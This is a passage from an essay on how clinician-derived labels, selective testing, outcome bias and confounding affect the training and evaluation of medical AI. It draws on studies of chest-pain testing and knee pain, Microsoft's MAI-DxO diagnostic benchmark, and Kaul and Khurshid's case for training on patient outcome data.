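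Among the highest-risk quarter of patients, 19 per cent had neither the test nor an ECG, and 4.3 per cent of these had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Frailty probably doesn't explain why physicians skipped the test in these patients. If they had recognised the danger but thought the patients too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

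The strongest evidence comes from differences between shifts at the triage desk. Patients at the highest predicted risk were about a third less likely to die within a year if they arrived during the shifts with the most testing than during those with the least. Patients on average did not benefit significantly. The comparison assumes that the shifts affected survival only through testing. Recorded characteristics such as age and sex did not differ significantly between shifts, and if care had been better overall on some shifts, lower-risk patients should have benefited too.

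Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked for the source of the errors. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom physicians tested, while one with 224 best predicted which tests led to treatment, so physicians seemed to judge risk too simply. They also gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. These errors are systematic, but the study did not directly measure anchoring or premature closure.

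A model trained to copy these physicians' decisions would probably learn to test too many patients with chest pain and to overlook patients with less typical signs of danger. Asking more physicians might not have helped, because the researchers also found over-testing and under-testing in a national sample of 4.4 million Medicare visits.

One of the labels still depended on clinicians' decisions. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent, which holds an artery open, or had bypass surgery. If cardiologists treat some patients unnecessarily, too many tests will appear useful, and the results would underestimate over-testing. The evidence for under-testing came from later events instead.

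### Predicting patients' knee pain

*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) examines why Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same arthritis grade, which radiologists commonly assign from an X-ray. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, or the grading system may miss something in it.

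In one study, researchers trained a neural network to use X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, instead of a radiologist's grade. The standard grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out, and more radiologists applying the same grading system would not have revealed it.

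Reported pain is not a confirmed diagnosis, and many things besides the state of the knee can affect it. The result also doesn't show that patients with high predictions would benefit from surgery. Showing that would require evidence about the effect of treatment.

### How outcomes can mislead

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. The rater described earlier would show this bias by favouring testing only for the 15 patients in 100 who turned out to have a clot. A developer who labelled advice to test as right or wrong according to the outcome would automatically make the same mistake.

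The developer can avoid this by asking the model for a probability and scoring that instead. Suppose the model says that the chance of a clot is *p*, and the penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the result, which is 1 for a clot and 0 for no clot. For patients like these, the average penalty is

0.15 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.85 × *p*².

The average penalty is lowest when *p* is 0.15. It is 0.1275 if the model predicts a 15 per cent risk, 0.142 if it predicts 3 per cent and 0.15 if it predicts no chance of a clot. The model therefore does best by giving the true risk, even though most of these patients have no clot. Kaul and Khurshid similarly argue that safe decisions require calibrated predictions, in which events given a 15 per cent chance happen about 15 per cent of the time, and that average accuracy is not enough. Whether a 15 per cent risk justifies a scan is still a value judgment.

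Treatment creates another difficulty because doctors usually give more of it to sicker patients. In this invented example, a treatment lowers the risk of death for both severely and mildly ill patients.

| Deaths | Severely ill | Mildly ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Untreated | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

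Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the treatment causes deaths. This distortion is called confounding, and comparing patients of similar severity removes it if the records show how ill each patient was. Successful treatment can also hide how dangerous a condition is. If blood thinners save most patients with clots, few of them will die, and a model trained to predict deaths could learn to rate clots as low risk.

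Even perfect records would show each patient's result only under the treatment they received. Kaul and Khurshid argue that this limits how much clinicians can learn about treatment from their own patients. A randomised trial can measure a treatment's effect on a group, because chance makes the treated and untreated patients alike on average, but it doesn't show which patients would have recovered anyway.

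One of Kaul and Khurshid's cases shows both the value and the limits of a single outcome. A 28-year-old woman had been admitted to hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis. She had a variant in the gene associated with cystic fibrosis, so her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. Kaul and Khurshid turned this into a multiple-choice question and gave it to Gemini using the automated checks behind RxQA, a test based on official drug labels. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer, because drug labels don't cover uses that regulators have not approved. When they also supplied the published case report, Gemini correctly chose "effective, with low certainty".

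The low certainty is appropriate because the woman might have recovered without the drug, although her nine admissions make that less likely. The example shows how a label taken from a document can be wrong, but one recovery is not enough to measure a treatment's effect.

### Microsoft's test with known diagnoses

Developers already use known diagnoses in some tests. *Science* published Microsoft's study of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) on 22 October 2026. The system coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A language model called the Gatekeeper reveals a finding only when the system or a physician asks for it.

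According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of these cases. Physicians reached it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. The physicians were generalists who worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle the most difficult cases.

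When a case has a known diagnosis, evaluators can see that a model is right even if most physicians are wrong, which a panel's ratings cannot show. The results also suggest that clinicians' feedback has not limited the underlying models to the level of a generalist physician on these cases. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes much of the system's improvement to better underlying models and reports that the system performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A high average score could still hide a particular error, such as overlooking clots in patients with known heart failure.

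Doctors discussed the journal's cases at conferences because the cases were difficult and instructive, so a system that suspected unusual diseases too readily might do well on them and badly in an ordinary clinic. Microsoft partly addressed this by estimating the cost of the tests that the system ordered and by including the emergency cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of hospital records. If the expected diagnosis for those cases was the one that physicians recorded, the answers would omit a clot that the physicians never looked for.

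If the system orders a test that the original doctors didn't, the Gatekeeper can generate a fictional result that fits the rest of the case. Some of the evidence leading to the real final diagnosis may therefore be fictional.

Microsoft's study tested diagnosis in simulations and did not measure patient outcomes. The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently.

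### How rarely developers use treatment outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid examined how often researchers test language models against real treatment outcomes. Among 4,609 clinical evaluations from a 2026 systematic review, they found 789 that at least nominally concerned treatment. Of these, 702 (89 per cent) used guidelines or human opinion as the ground truth. Only 180 focused on treatment and could serve as reusable benchmarks, and 16 of the 4,609 were reusable treatment benchmarks that used real outcomes.

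MedHELM, a well-known test, combines many medical datasets, but Kaul and Khurshid found only two that even nominally concerned treatment planning. In one, the model reads the start of a clinical note and writes a treatment plan, which the developers compare with a later part of the same note. This comparison shows whether the model agrees with what the doctor did, but it doesn't show whether the treatment worked.

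Tests based on clinical trials come closer, but their labels may not measure patients' health. A trial can fail because too few people enroll or because its sponsor changes strategy. CTO, one of these tests, infers some missing results from the sponsor's share price.

Kaul and Khurshid also compared the training data of general medical models released since 2023. The language models learned from web pages, research papers, guidelines and exam questions, and some also learned from patients' notes or images. None of the large language models in the comparison trained on records linking patients' treatments to their later outcomes. The only models that did were smaller ones that process sequences of events from health records instead of language. The comparison depends partly on what developers disclosed, and it excludes models built for very specific tasks.

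Outcomes can also enter training indirectly. In CLR-voyance, the inpatient project described earlier, a language model may use what later happened to a patient when it writes the rubric that supplies rewards. This could help the model include a diagnosis that the original doctors initially missed. But a patient's later course shows only the effects of the care they received and may not reveal a disease that nobody found.

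Kaul and Khurshid recommend training models more on records that follow patients over time, such as CRITICAL, a dataset covering about 400,000 critical care patients before, during and after intensive care. They suggest testing models by asking them to predict the results of completed randomised trials. Those trials would have to be absent from the model's training text, since the model could otherwise repeat the published results.

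### Objections to using outcome data

Patients may not want developers to train on their medical histories. Kaul and Khurshid reply that medical models already use sensitive patient data, and that outcomes are no more sensitive than the rest of that data. They also argue that researchers usually estimate treatment effects for groups and can therefore use differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. Their first argument is weak because the existing use of patient data may itself be objectionable. Differential privacy is a better answer, but the noise makes it harder to learn about rare diseases and small groups of patients.

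Kaul and Khurshid largely accept the objection that the data are not good enough, and concede that most databases are not ready for large-scale training. Health records are scattered and hard to access, and although US law requires standard formats, two hospitals can still use the same format to mean different things. Kaul and Khurshid propose a shift over several years, with the kind of investment that developers have already made in preparing text. Better formatting would not solve the selective labels problem, however, because even a perfectly organised record omits a clot that nobody looked for.

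Randomised trials also have flaws. They may be too small, participants may drop out or discover which treatment they are receiving, and strict entry rules may exclude the kinds of patients doctors usually see. Kaul and Khurshid argue that these flaws are recorded features of a trial, so a model can learn how they affect results and separate the bias from the treatment's true effect. This is plausible, but the model would need enough comparable trials to learn how much each flaw changes the results. Kaul and Khurshid also acknowledge that trials measure average effects, and that drawing conclusions about individual patients requires stronger assumptions.

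Another objection is that hospitals will insist on models that follow guidelines and agree with clinicians. Kaul and Khurshid respond that medical evidence is full of uncertainty and controversy, and that AI should help resolve them instead of only repeating current opinion. In the short term, though, a model that departs from a guideline for good reasons may be hard to distinguish from one that is wrong.

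Developers could start by using outcomes only to estimate how often raters are wrong, which takes much less data. CleanRM, the method described earlier for correcting unreliable ratings, requires some clean labels, and experts who share the raters' error cannot supply them. Developers could instead use a few hundred breathless patients with known heart failure, all scanned regardless of what their physician suspected, to estimate how often raters wrongly reject a clot test. They could then correct the ratings of similar cases without knowing each patient's outcome.
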